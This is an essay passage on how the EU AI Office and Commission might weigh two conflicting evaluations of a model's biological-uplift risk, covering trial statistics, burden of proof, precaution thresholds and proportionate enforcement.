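Suppose the AI Office has two reports on whether a model already on the market helps novices with a dangerous biological procedure. One evaluator ran a trial with 60 people. With the model, 12 of 30 completed a harmless version of the procedure, compared with 8 of 30 without it. The evaluator concludes that the trial did not show that the model helps. The other evaluator asked five virologists to probe the model, and they found that it could correct mistakes that usually stop novices. That evaluator concludes that the risk is serious. Both evaluators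 have good records in proficiency tests.

The reports conflict less than they seem to. The success rate in the trial was 13 percentage points higher with the model, but the 95% interval runs from about 10 points lower to 37 points higher. The trial is therefore compatible with both no effect and the large effect that the virologists fear.

Some of the disagreement may also come from choices that better measurement can't settle. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what GPT-6 Astra could do. This avoids underestimating the model but may overestimate it. An evaluator that counted refusals as failures would get a lower score from the same transcripts. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that risk exists independently of the people who assess it, but that any description of it depends on their judgement.

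The AI Office should therefore first have the evaluators exchange transcripts and write down where they disagree. They might agree that the model's advice is correct and disagree only about whether a novice could follow it. A third evaluator could test that one question, and all of them should agree beforehand on what result would change their minds. Repeating the whole trial would be much more burdensome, because narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would require about 335 participants, more than five times as many.

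Meanwhile, the two reports are more than enough to justify further investigation. If the virologists documented their findings well, an order to reduce the risk is probably justified too, since the trial can't rule out a large effect. The provider could, for example, block detailed help with that procedure. Withdrawing the whole model would be hard to defend until the provider had tried this.

Neither report would justify a fine, because neither shows that the provider broke a rule. But if the provider had received the virologists' report and left it out when the Commission asked for all its evaluations, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer, whichever evaluator turned out to be right.

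If the Commission opens proceedings, it should put both reports in the file. The provider's experts would look for the reassuring one, and a court would trust the Commission more if it had explained why that report did not settle the matter.

### Precaution or proof?

The case for precaution is that wrongly allowing a model could kill people, whereas wrongly delaying it for a month costs its provider and customers money. Suppose a restriction would cost €200 million and would certainly prevent a harm that would do €20 billion of damage. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of that harm without it is above 1% (200 ÷ 20,000), so a regulator that waited until the harm was more likely than not would wait far too long.

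But the answer depends heavily on the size of the assumed harm. At €1 billion, the threshold rises to 20%. Anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify stopping any model on almost no evidence. This is a good reason to require a concrete route to harm, as the words "substantiated" and "identifiable" in the Act suggest.

There are other arguments for a higher burden of proof. If dangerous models are rare, most alarms from an imperfect test will be false. Withdrawing a useful model also harms the people who rely on it, including doctors and security teams. And if one alarming report were enough to stop a product, providers would avoid any evaluator likely to write one, and the Commission could end up with less evidence than it has now.

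The standard of proof should depend on how easily the Commission can undo its decision. One credible evaluation might justify a 30-day restriction on a single capability, with a second evaluator starting work at once. Extending the restriction would require the second evaluator's support, or a good explanation of why the two disagreed. A fine can wait for full proof, because the delay puts nobody in danger. The argument for acting early is strongest just before a provider releases a model's weights for download, since no recall can reach every copy.
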